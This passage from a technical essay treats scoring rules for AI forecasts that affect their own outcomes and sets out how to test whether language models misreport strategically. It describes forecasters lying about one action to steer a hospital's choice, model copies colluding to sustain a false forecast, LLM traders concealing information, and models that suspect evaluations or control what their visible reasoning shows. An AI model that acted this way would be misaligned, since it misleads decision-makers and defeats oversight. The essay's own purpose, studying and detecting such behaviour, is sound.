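r − f(r) = f′(r)(r − ½).

The gap on the left disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the report is exactly one half.

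### How far the best report can stray

The same condition limits the error. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the best Brier report r differs from the resulting probability by at most L × |r − ½|, and so by at most L/2. If L is below 1, f has only one fixed point, and r lies within L/(1 − L) × |r − ½| of it. The start-up example reaches both limits, with gaps of 0.11 and 0.15. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when L is 1 or more, the distance to a fixed point has no useful limit.

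The log score does better here. Under it, the best report for the start-up is about 0.87, which produces a probability of 0.82. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes under the quadratic score. On average, the best report was 0.10 from the distribution it produced and 0.15 from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance between lists of probabilities.

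For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the gap arbitrarily small with a rule whose weight w(r) grows exponentially with the report. But to keep the gap within 0.01 when L is 0.25, the rule must penalize errors near 0.75 about 270,000 times as heavily as errors near 0.25. A model trained on such a rule would learn almost nothing about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this kind of guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

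Even under the exponential rule, the forecaster prefers some fixed points to others. In the bank example, it prefers a report near 0.9, and under the mirror-image rule it prefers one near 0.1. The designer would have to know in advance which outcome to discourage.

### Training that treats the outcome as given

These results concern a forecaster that takes its own influence into account, which training does not necessarily produce. Suppose a developer publishes a forecast, observes how often such events happen, retrains the model to match, and repeats the process. Starting from 0.50, the start-up forecast moves to 0.73, 0.78 and then 0.80, where it stays. Each round fits the forecast to outcomes that have already happened, so nothing rewards the model for changing them. In the bank example, any starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and any above it leads to 0.9. The final forecast is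 honest either way, but whether the bank is likely to fail depends on an arbitrary starting point.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this separation into a design rule. Training uses a fixed dataset, and no update or choice between saved versions may depend on what a deployed forecast caused. Later outcomes can be used only as ordinary data for a subsequent training run. The predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and separate code then chooses among the fixed points using explicit criteria that people can audit. If there is no fixed point, the code looks for the forecast that comes closest.

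This design lets a person choose the 10 per cent bank forecast openly, instead of letting the score determine it. But its safety theorem assumes that training doesn't greatly raise the share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues argue that this assumption is plausible but don't prove it for a real training method.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

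Another remedy is to score only the forecasts that nobody read. Rubi and Johannes describe a version in which the developer hides a small random share of forecasts until their questions resolve, and trains the model only on those. The model doesn't know beforehand which ones. Since a hidden forecast can't affect its own outcome, a proper score rewards the model for stating how likely the event is if nobody reads the forecast.

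That may not be the probability the reader wants. If the start-up would have a 65 per cent chance without any forecast, the honest answer is 0.65, but publishing it raises the chance to 76 per cent. The method is also slow, because the developer learns only from the hidden cases, and wasteful, because the developer can't use those forecasts while they matter.

People who can't see the answer to an important question will probably ask it again in other words. If the second answer is published, it can change the outcome used to score the first forecast, so a developer would need to hide every forecast about the same event.

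Scoring only a small share of forecasts also strengthens the incentive to misreport for the sake of other later rewards. Suppose the developer scores one forecast in a hundred with the Brier score, and publishing a forecast brings a later reward of 0.002 times the reported probability. If every forecast were scored, this reward would shift the report by 0.001. Here it shifts the report by about 0.1, because the forecaster almost always gets the later reward and is seldom penalized for misreporting. Multiplying the scores that are given by 100 restores the balance between the score and the later reward, but makes training much noisier.

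The protection also weakens when several companies use such forecasters. Each forecaster predicts a world in which its own forecast is hidden but its rival's is not. Rubi and Johannes point out that the only stable pairs of forecasts are then fixed points, so the bank could again end up at 0.1 or 0.9.

### Asking about a world without the forecast

A developer could instead publish every forecast but ask the AI to predict what would happen if nobody read it. This avoids hiding useful answers, but the forecasts can't be scored against real outcomes because the world they describe is imaginary. Training could then favour whichever version of that world is easiest to model.

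The question also needs careful wording. Rubi and Johannes note that if it asks about a world in which this forecaster doesn't exist, people there would probably build another one and ask it the same thing. If the question rules out all forecasters, it describes a world so different from ours that the answer may be of little use. One reader of their post suggested asking about a world in which forecasters exist but nobody can ever read their forecasts, which removes the reason to build a replacement.

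Rubi and Johannes also consider replacing the forecast with a fixed number from a simple model. If investors saw 0.50 for the start-up, the correct forecast would be 0.725. This version is easier to check because a developer could publish the simple model's number for a random sample of questions and score the hidden forecasts against the outcomes.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, keep the forecast public and remove the uncertainty term from the score. They need at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. If a fraction m of n such events happen, the penalty is

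(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The formula's expected value is (r − f(r))², so every fixed point has an expected score of zero and every other report does worse. A hospital with many similar patients could use this formula, but a newspaper forecasting a single bank run could not.

The penalty also weakens the incentive to steer later questions. A forecaster that can always find a fixed point expects zero penalty whether a question is hard or easy, but one that makes mistakes would still benefit from questions on which it makes fewer.

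A second forecaster can serve the same purpose for a single event. Suppose one forecaster publishes r, and another sees it and submits a forecast that stays hidden until the event resolves. Each receives its own score minus the other's. The second does best by reporting f(r), which leaves the first with an expected reward of −(r − f(r))². *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a post accompanying a paper on the method, states that if a fixed point exists, both forecasters report the same one in any given equilibrium, and neither has an incentive to favour one fixed point over another. The order matters because, if the organiser instead picks at random which forecast to publish, some response functions make an honest fixed point unstable.

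### Competing over what would happen under each action

Indifference between fixed points still leaves what happens to the bank undetermined, and some problems have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. The risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. There is no fixed point because any forecast above 70 per cent is too high and any other forecast is too low. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is exactly 70 per cent, and at that forecast the patient does not receive the extra care.

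The hospital can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one for each action, and choosing the action with the lower risk. Once the action is fixed, the forecast no longer affects the outcome. But a single forecaster can lie about one action to make the hospital choose the other. If it honestly reports a risk of 90 per cent without care and 20 per cent with care, the hospital provides care and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If it says that care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, the hospital withholds care, the expected penalty falls to 0.09, and nobody tests the false forecast. Choosing every action some of the time and reweighting the scores would restore the incentive to be honest, but the hospital would have to deny some patients care at random.

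Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The hospital judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. Suppose Alice claims care leads to a 95 per cent risk, while Bob honestly says 20 per cent. The hospital believes Bob and provides care, and Alice loses 0.56 to him. If both lie, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. Making the patient's fate more predictable gains the forecasters nothing, because it improves both scores equally.

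The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each maximises its own score, taking the others' reports as given. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose with full information, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, though no one gains by lying about them. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

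The actions must be specific, or forecasters can influence the details left open. Asking about every plan separately would take too long, so the principal can repeatedly split the list of plans in half and ask which half leads to the better result. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand plans.

### Competition against simply removing the incentive

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The ordinary training deliberately rewarded models for the effect of their forecasts on the chosen action. These models became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained on zero-sum scores avoided both problems.

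A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice and compared three ways of retraining them. The first stopped rewarding the model for its effect on the choice. The second scored the model against an identical frozen copy, which had almost the same effect as the first because the training updates were nearly identical. The third switched off random parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from one model, then scored them against each other. This removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the first method, but its advantage over the second was too small to distinguish from noise.

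Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecast scores better when the principal takes the disputed action. The networks in these experiments followed a training signal and did not reason about their opponents, so the results provide little evidence about collusion between capable models.

### What happens when the game repeats

Hudson's assumptions imply that the theorem still holds over repeated rounds, provided that the forecasters care only about their scores and the principal uses the same rule every time. An honest forecaster that knows the true probabilities expects a score of at least zero in every round, whatever the others do. With two forecasters, the scores always add up to zero, so neither can expect more than zero in equilibrium, and neither can use future scores to reward the other for lying now. Neither gains by making later questions easier.

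A shared interest outside the scores changes this. Suppose two copies of a model both gain w whenever the hospital withholds extra care. In a single round, each has a reason to abandon their joint lie and gain 0.56 unless w is larger than that. If the game continues and each future round counts for 0.9 of the one before, abandoning the lie also ends the later gains, so lying together becomes worthwhile once w exceeds about 0.056. Repetition therefore lets a shared interest one-tenth as large sustain the lie, though it doesn't create that interest.

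Copies can fail to compete even without such an interest. If each assumes that the other will give the same report it does, both expect a score of zero for any report, true or false. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* proposes using copies to give the forecasters the same beliefs, but only if each treats the other's report as fixed. It describes how to ensure this as an open problem.

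Different models are less likely to share an interest, but they also have different information. If Bob has no information and always forecasts 50 per cent, his Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so Alice again gains from predictable outcomes. If the hospital averages their forecasts, misreporting the 95 per cent risk would let Alice lead it to withhold care and would raise her expected score from 0.09 to 0.16.

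The post conjectures that forecasters with different private information could reach the best shared forecast by reporting publicly several times, under some suitable scoring and decision rule. This is unproven because a forecaster might bluff early, as Alice did in the market games. In more recent work, Boeken and colleagues cite Hudson's scheme as a solution without examining repeated play, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between several of their predictors to future work. A developer choosing forecasters for joint scoring therefore faces a trade-off, since copies of one forecaster are more likely to share the beliefs that the theorem requires, but also more likely to share the interests that can defeat it.

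## Testing whether a model misreports because of later rounds

Payoff calculations show when a forward-looking forecaster would gain by misreporting, but not whether a particular language model actually misreports. The model might not look ahead, might look ahead and miscalculate, or might report honestly even when a lie would earn more. Testing this requires an experiment that changes the later rounds and keeps everything else the same.

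### Three traders and one price

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) put language models into prediction markets that used a market scoring rule with the log score. Three traders took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each traded once, twice or three times. They bet on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million, which depended on three facts about its sales. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false. Every trader knew how the facts determined the answer and privately learned one or two of the facts. Together, the traders always knew enough to work out the answer.

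Galanis used four versions of the market. In the table, a market counts as correct if its final price was within ten percentage points of the truth.

| Market | Each trader knows | The answer is "yes" if | Honest prices, rounds 1 to 3 | Correct, January models | Correct, April models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are true (all are) | 75%, 100%, 100% | 68.5% | 80.6% |
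| Medium | One fact | All three are true (one is false) | 25%, 50%, 0% | 69.3% | 100% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are true (all are) | 25%, 50%, 100% | 44.0% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true (all three are) | 50%, 50%, 0% | 18.7% | 16.7% |

In the easy market, an honest first trader who knows that one fact is true moves the price to 75 per cent. The second trader can infer that fact from the price, add its own, and move the price to 100 per cent. The very hard market adapts a well-known logic puzzle. Its price should stay at 50 per cent in the second round, and the third trader has to learn something from the lack of movement.

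In some prompts, Galanis told the traders to maximise their expected payoff in the current round and ignore the future. In others, the traders were to maximise the total over all rounds and consider how each trade would affect the other traders' beliefs. Galanis also varied the opening price, the number of rounds and whether traders could post public messages, which made 144 set-ups in all.

In January 2026, twelve teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, traded in 1,772 markets. The same teams traded in another 1,728 after reading a summary of the first results. In April, four teams built from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro traded in 576 more.

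The April models did better in every kind of market except the very hard ones, where only the type of mistake changed. The share of these markets that ended confidently wrong fell from 30 to 10 per cent, while the share that ended near 50 per cent rose from 38 to 66 per cent.

In the January markets, the instruction to think about all rounds made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final price.

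### Why the final price is the wrong place to look

This null result is weak evidence of honesty. Ostrovsky's theorem implies that the price should converge on the truth whether or not traders look ahead. The final price would therefore be the same whether the models ignored the instruction or followed it perfectly and withheld information until their last turn. Galanis recognises this ambiguity and examines the traders' messages to resolve it.

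By Galanis's own calculation, the experiment could also have missed an effect on the final price in the typical hard market, even one large enough to remove the whole error. In the typical very hard market, it could have detected a moderate effect.

Withholding would show up in the first trade, and it is profitable in these markets. One example is an easy market with six rounds and an opening price of 50 per cent, where the other two traders are honest and infer nothing if the first trader holds back. An honest first trade earns £13 on average and leaves the first trader nothing to earn in round 4. If the first trader waits, the other two traders' facts will disagree half the time, which brings the price back to 50 per cent. The first trader can then settle the question and earn £69, so waiting earns £35 on average. Waiting also earns more in the other three markets, once the first trader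 has moved the opening price to the forecast that someone with no private information would give.

In all of the six-round markets, the first trader has no reason to be honest early. In a three-round market, nobody trades twice, so each trader does best by trading honestly. Comparing first trades between three-round and six-round markets would test for withholding far more directly than comparing final prices.

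Even a first trade can be a poor guide to belief. In one easy market that Galanis reproduces, the first trader correctly calculated a probability of 75 per cent in its private notes. It then bought enough shares to push the price from 50 to 99.5 per cent, and wrote that this price was still below its belief. At its own estimate of 75 per cent, the trade had an expected loss of about £65, whereas stopping at 75 per cent would have had an expected gain of £13.

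This was probably a mistake, though an observer who saw only the price might take it for a bluff. The prompt listed the effects of buying up to 20 shares, then a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the maximum. In that format, the listed prices would have jumped from 55 per cent to over 90, with none near the honest price. A test of honesty should let the model state a probability directly.

### What the traders told one another

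Every trader also wrote private notes that it could read on later turns, and in about half of the markets it could post a public message. The notes averaged 83.5 words and the messages 40, but this is weak evidence of secrecy because the notes also had to hold the trader's calculations. Galanis therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public message revealed the trader's private information, left it out or stated the opposite. For instance, the trader that overshot 75 per cent recorded in its notes which fact it knew, but told the others only that its analysis favoured "yes".

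Neither the instruction to think about all rounds nor the length of the market had a detectable effect on how much traders concealed. After adjusting for the round, traders concealed about as much in three-round markets, where they had no later turn in which to benefit from it, as in nine-round ones. They therefore seem to have concealed more out of habit than to gain in later rounds.

Traders revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9. In nine-round markets, the odds of a more concealing message were about 46 per cent lower in round 6 than in round 1. But whoever trades in round 6 trades again in round 9, so a trader planning ahead would still have had a reason to conceal its information in round 6. The first and second traders had their last turns in rounds 7 and 8, when being open could no longer hurt them in later rounds, yet they revealed no more than in round 1, within the margin of error.

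Galanis concludes that the traders were responding to round numbers and not reasoning backwards from their own last turn. The third trader always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so something about that position might explain the pattern instead, but that explanation doesn't involve planning either.

Another change to the prompt had a larger effect. Traders who had read the summary of earlier results, which mentioned that public messages don't affect accuracy, concealed more, and the gap between their notes and their messages grew by about 15 words. A model can thus become more secretive because of what it reads, even when its payoffs stay the same.

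The message analysis covers only the January models, and Galanis gives no separate estimate of how the April models responded to the instruction to think about all rounds. Developers have since released stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and the January models' failure to plan is only weak evidence that these models would also fail to plan.

### Reading a belief from decisions

To tell whether a report is honest, a tester needs a measure of the model's belief that doesn't come from the report. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the model's decisions as that measure in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a disease. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

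One test is whether the stated probability includes all the information the model used to decide. Among patients the model gave a 30 per cent chance of being ill, those it diagnosed may turn out to be ill more often than those it cleared. If so, its decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

The other is whether decisions follow the stated probabilities. As the probability of illness rises, the model should move towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Let s(a, p) be the share of cases in which the model takes action a after stating p. Let d(a) be how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if not. Then

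sum over actions of s(a, p) × d(a)

must not fall as p rises. The tester doesn't know what the model values, so the method searches for any values of d that fit.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both checks exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities. The result allows for partly random choices and requires no assumptions about the model's preferences.

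One study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Decisions clearly followed the stated probabilities in nine combinations, went against them in one, and were consistent with a weak relationship in the other six. A model's stated probabilities can therefore leave out information that is reflected in its decisions, even when no later round gives it a reason to misreport.

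Both checks miss the simplest kind of misreport, a constant shift. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to every belief up to 0.90 because of a later reward, so it reports 0.70 when it believes 0.60. Its reports still distinguish the same cases as its beliefs and put them in the same order, so it passes. Yamin and colleagues warn that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

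To detect a uniform exaggeration, the tester needs to offer the model choices whose relative value the tester knows. One option can give the model a point if the event happens, and the other can be a lottery that gives it a point with a stated probability. A model that thinks the event is 60 per cent likely should choose the event over a 55 per cent lottery, but choose a 65 per cent lottery over the event. Varying the lottery's probability narrows down the model's belief. Because the prize is the same either way, the model's attitude to risk doesn't affect its choice. The test does assume that the model prefers getting the point to not getting it, and that it expects nothing else to depend on its choice.

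Bet sizes are harder to convert into probabilities. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) had three models predict whether other models would answer maths questions correctly, and bet a fictional currency at even odds. The models were right on 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, and on 74 per cent of bets of 1,000 or less. They were evidently surer of their larger bets, but the stakes don't show how sure. With a limited bankroll, a bettor that only wanted to maximise its expected balance would bet the maximum on its surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest.

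When researchers have access to a model's internals, they can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Yamin and colleagues point out that many probes learn from labelled examples, which add outside information. The probe may therefore detect something other than the model's own belief.

### Changing only the later round

A tester can combine these methods as follows:

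1. Give the model a fixed set of evidence and don't let it search for more. Include some questions for which the evidence determines the right probability, such as a coin with a hint that is right 80 per cent of the time.
2. Ask for a neutral report, with one Brier score and no later round. In separate conversations, offer choices between the event and a stated chance.
3. Ask the same question again with a later round added. Vary whether the round exists and what it pays, and keep the rest of the wording the same.
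4. Have the model play Alice in both of the market games described earlier, with and without her second turn.
5. Run every condition many times in new conversations, and assign the conditions at random.

In some trials, the later round should give a reward that doesn't depend on the report. Comparing these trials with the neutral condition shows whether merely mentioning the future affects the answer. The tester should also run trials in which a higher report lowers the later reward. Otherwise, the effect of a prompt that made the model more optimistic would look like a response to the incentive.

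The table shows the reports that a forward-looking forecaster would give if it cared only about its total payoff. The lone forecaster assigns the event a probability of 60 per cent and receives a Brier score for its current report.

| Condition | Best report with no later round | Best report with the later round |
|---|---|---|
| Lone forecaster, fixed later reward | 60% | 60% |
| Lone forecaster, later reward of 0.2 × the report | 60% | 70% |
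| Lone forecaster, later penalty of 0.2 × the report | 60% | 50% |
| Coin with two hints, Alice's hint says "yes" | 80% | 80% |
| Both bits must be 1, Alice's bit is 1 | 50% | 25% (silence) |

In the coin game, Alice has a second turn but still does best by being honest on the first, which provides the comparison that Galanis's markets lacked. In the two-bit game, she earns more by bluffing a trusting Bob than by staying silent. The tester can therefore start with a version where she can only publish her honest forecast or leave the figure unchanged, then run a second version that allows any number, to see whether she lies.

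A model might also fail to respond to the payoffs because it doesn't understand them. To check this, the tester can ask it in a separate conversation which report would earn the most in total. Another version of the test instructs the model to maximise its total, as in half of Galanis's markets. The version that matters most for honesty describes the payments and leaves the model to decide what to do.

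The neutral prompt needs a check too, since describing the score may change the answer. When Yamin and colleagues added to the prompt that a squared-error penalty would apply, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did between repeated runs of the same prompt. Llama's probabilities changed substantially more.

### Separating misreports from noise

A single pair of reports is weak evidence, because a model's answers vary even without an incentive, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' selection experiment. Suppose repeated reports on one question have a standard deviation of 0.15. The tester then needs about 35 reports per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a shift of 0.02 with the same probability requires about 880 per condition.

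The tester should compare the model's average reports on the same questions under different conditions. The model's ordinary mistakes about a question then affect both averages and mostly cancel out. Asking many questions is better than repeating one question hundreds of times, because the model may respond to the incentive on only some questions.

Repetition shows what the model tends to report but not what the right probability is. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found that copies of one small model tended to get the same questions wrong, with a correlation of about 0.70 between their errors. They estimate how many independent forecasters N copies are worth as

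N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand are worth hardly any more. A tester therefore can't use the average of many runs as a substitute for the truth. This is one reason to include questions for which the right probability follows from the evidence.

### Reading the results

A model's reports may stay the same in every condition and match the beliefs that its choices imply. If the model also fails to say which report would earn the most, it may be unable to exploit the later round, and a more capable version might behave differently. The result is more reassuring if the model can name the most profitable report and gives it when told to maximise its total, but otherwise states its belief. In that case, it could have gained by misreporting but didn't, at least for rewards of the size tested.

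If reports rise when a later round rewards high numbers and fall when it penalises them, the model is responding to the incentive. Doubling the reward should roughly double the shift. A shift that is smaller than predicted but still proportional suggests that the model discounts the later round or assigns it a probability below one. If reports move the same way in both cases, the wording is a more likely cause than the incentive.

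Silence has several possible meanings as well:

- If Alice stays silent only in the two-bit game, and only when she has a second turn, she is following the incentive.
- If she stays silent in both games, with or without a second turn, she is probably secretive by habit, as Galanis's traders seem to have been.
- If she stays silent in both games but only when she has a second turn, she may be following a crude rule to wait whenever possible. The rule costs her money in the coin game, but her early forecasts are still unreliable because of a later round.

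A model can also distort its report equally in every condition. For example, a model that expects developers to keep optimistic forecasters might always add five points. Its reports would then be the same across conditions, and it would look unaffected by later rounds. Comparing its neutral report with its choices might reveal the distortion. But if the model suspects that developers study its choices, it may distort those in the same way.

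To test for that kind of stake, the tester has to vary the suspected cause itself. For example, the tester could tell the model in some conversations that nobody will use the forecast to decide which version to keep. The test works only if the model believes this.

### When the model doubts that the scoring is real

The main threat to any such test is that the model may not believe the payments it reads about. A later round that exists only in the prompt gives a sceptical model no reason to misreport. If the model trusts the present score but thinks there is only a chance b that the later reward is real, its best report becomes

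r = q + bV′(r)/2.

If b is 0.3, the predicted shift in the main example falls from 0.10 to 0.03, and detecting it takes about 390 reports per condition instead of 35. A tester who expected the full 0.10 might conclude that the model was honest when it only doubted that the later rewards would come. The same model might misreport in use, where the later rewards are obvious.

A model that suspects it is in a test of honesty may behave better than usual, or it may guess that the tester wants to see strategic play and act strategically for that reason. Randomly assigning the conditions doesn't fully solve this, because a prompt that describes a tempting later reward looks more like a test than one that doesn't.

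Recent models often think about this possibility. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a recent model that, in the great majority of cases, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That work studied AI agents, not forecasters, but a prompt that spells out several rounds of payments would probably make a forecasting model suspicious too.

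Reading the model's reasoning for signs of doubt is only a partial check. UK AISI also found that models have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, and that they solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind those findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than they expected. A tester can still compare runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. But the model may be suspicious without saying so in its reasoning, and whatever made it suspicious may also have changed its forecast.

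The tester can reduce the problem by making the later round real. A company that already uses a model for daily forecasts could randomly divide its ordinary questions into two groups. In one group only, today's forecast would affect how many questions the model gets tomorrow. The company would tell the model the true rule in each case, and the questions would look the same as on any other day. The company may get worse forecasts in the first group, and the test covers only one later reward, which may not influence the model.

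A developer can test the training instead of the finished model. This avoids the question of trust, because rewards change a model's weights whether or not the model believes in them. The developer would train one copy of the model on the two-bit game with both of Alice's turns in one episode and another copy with each turn in its own episode, then compare their first forecasts. If only the first copy learns to stay silent, adding up the rewards from both turns caused it. If both copies do, a later reward may be affecting training in another way, such as through the choice of which version to keep. The comparison can't reveal a stake that the model had before this training, because both copies would share it.
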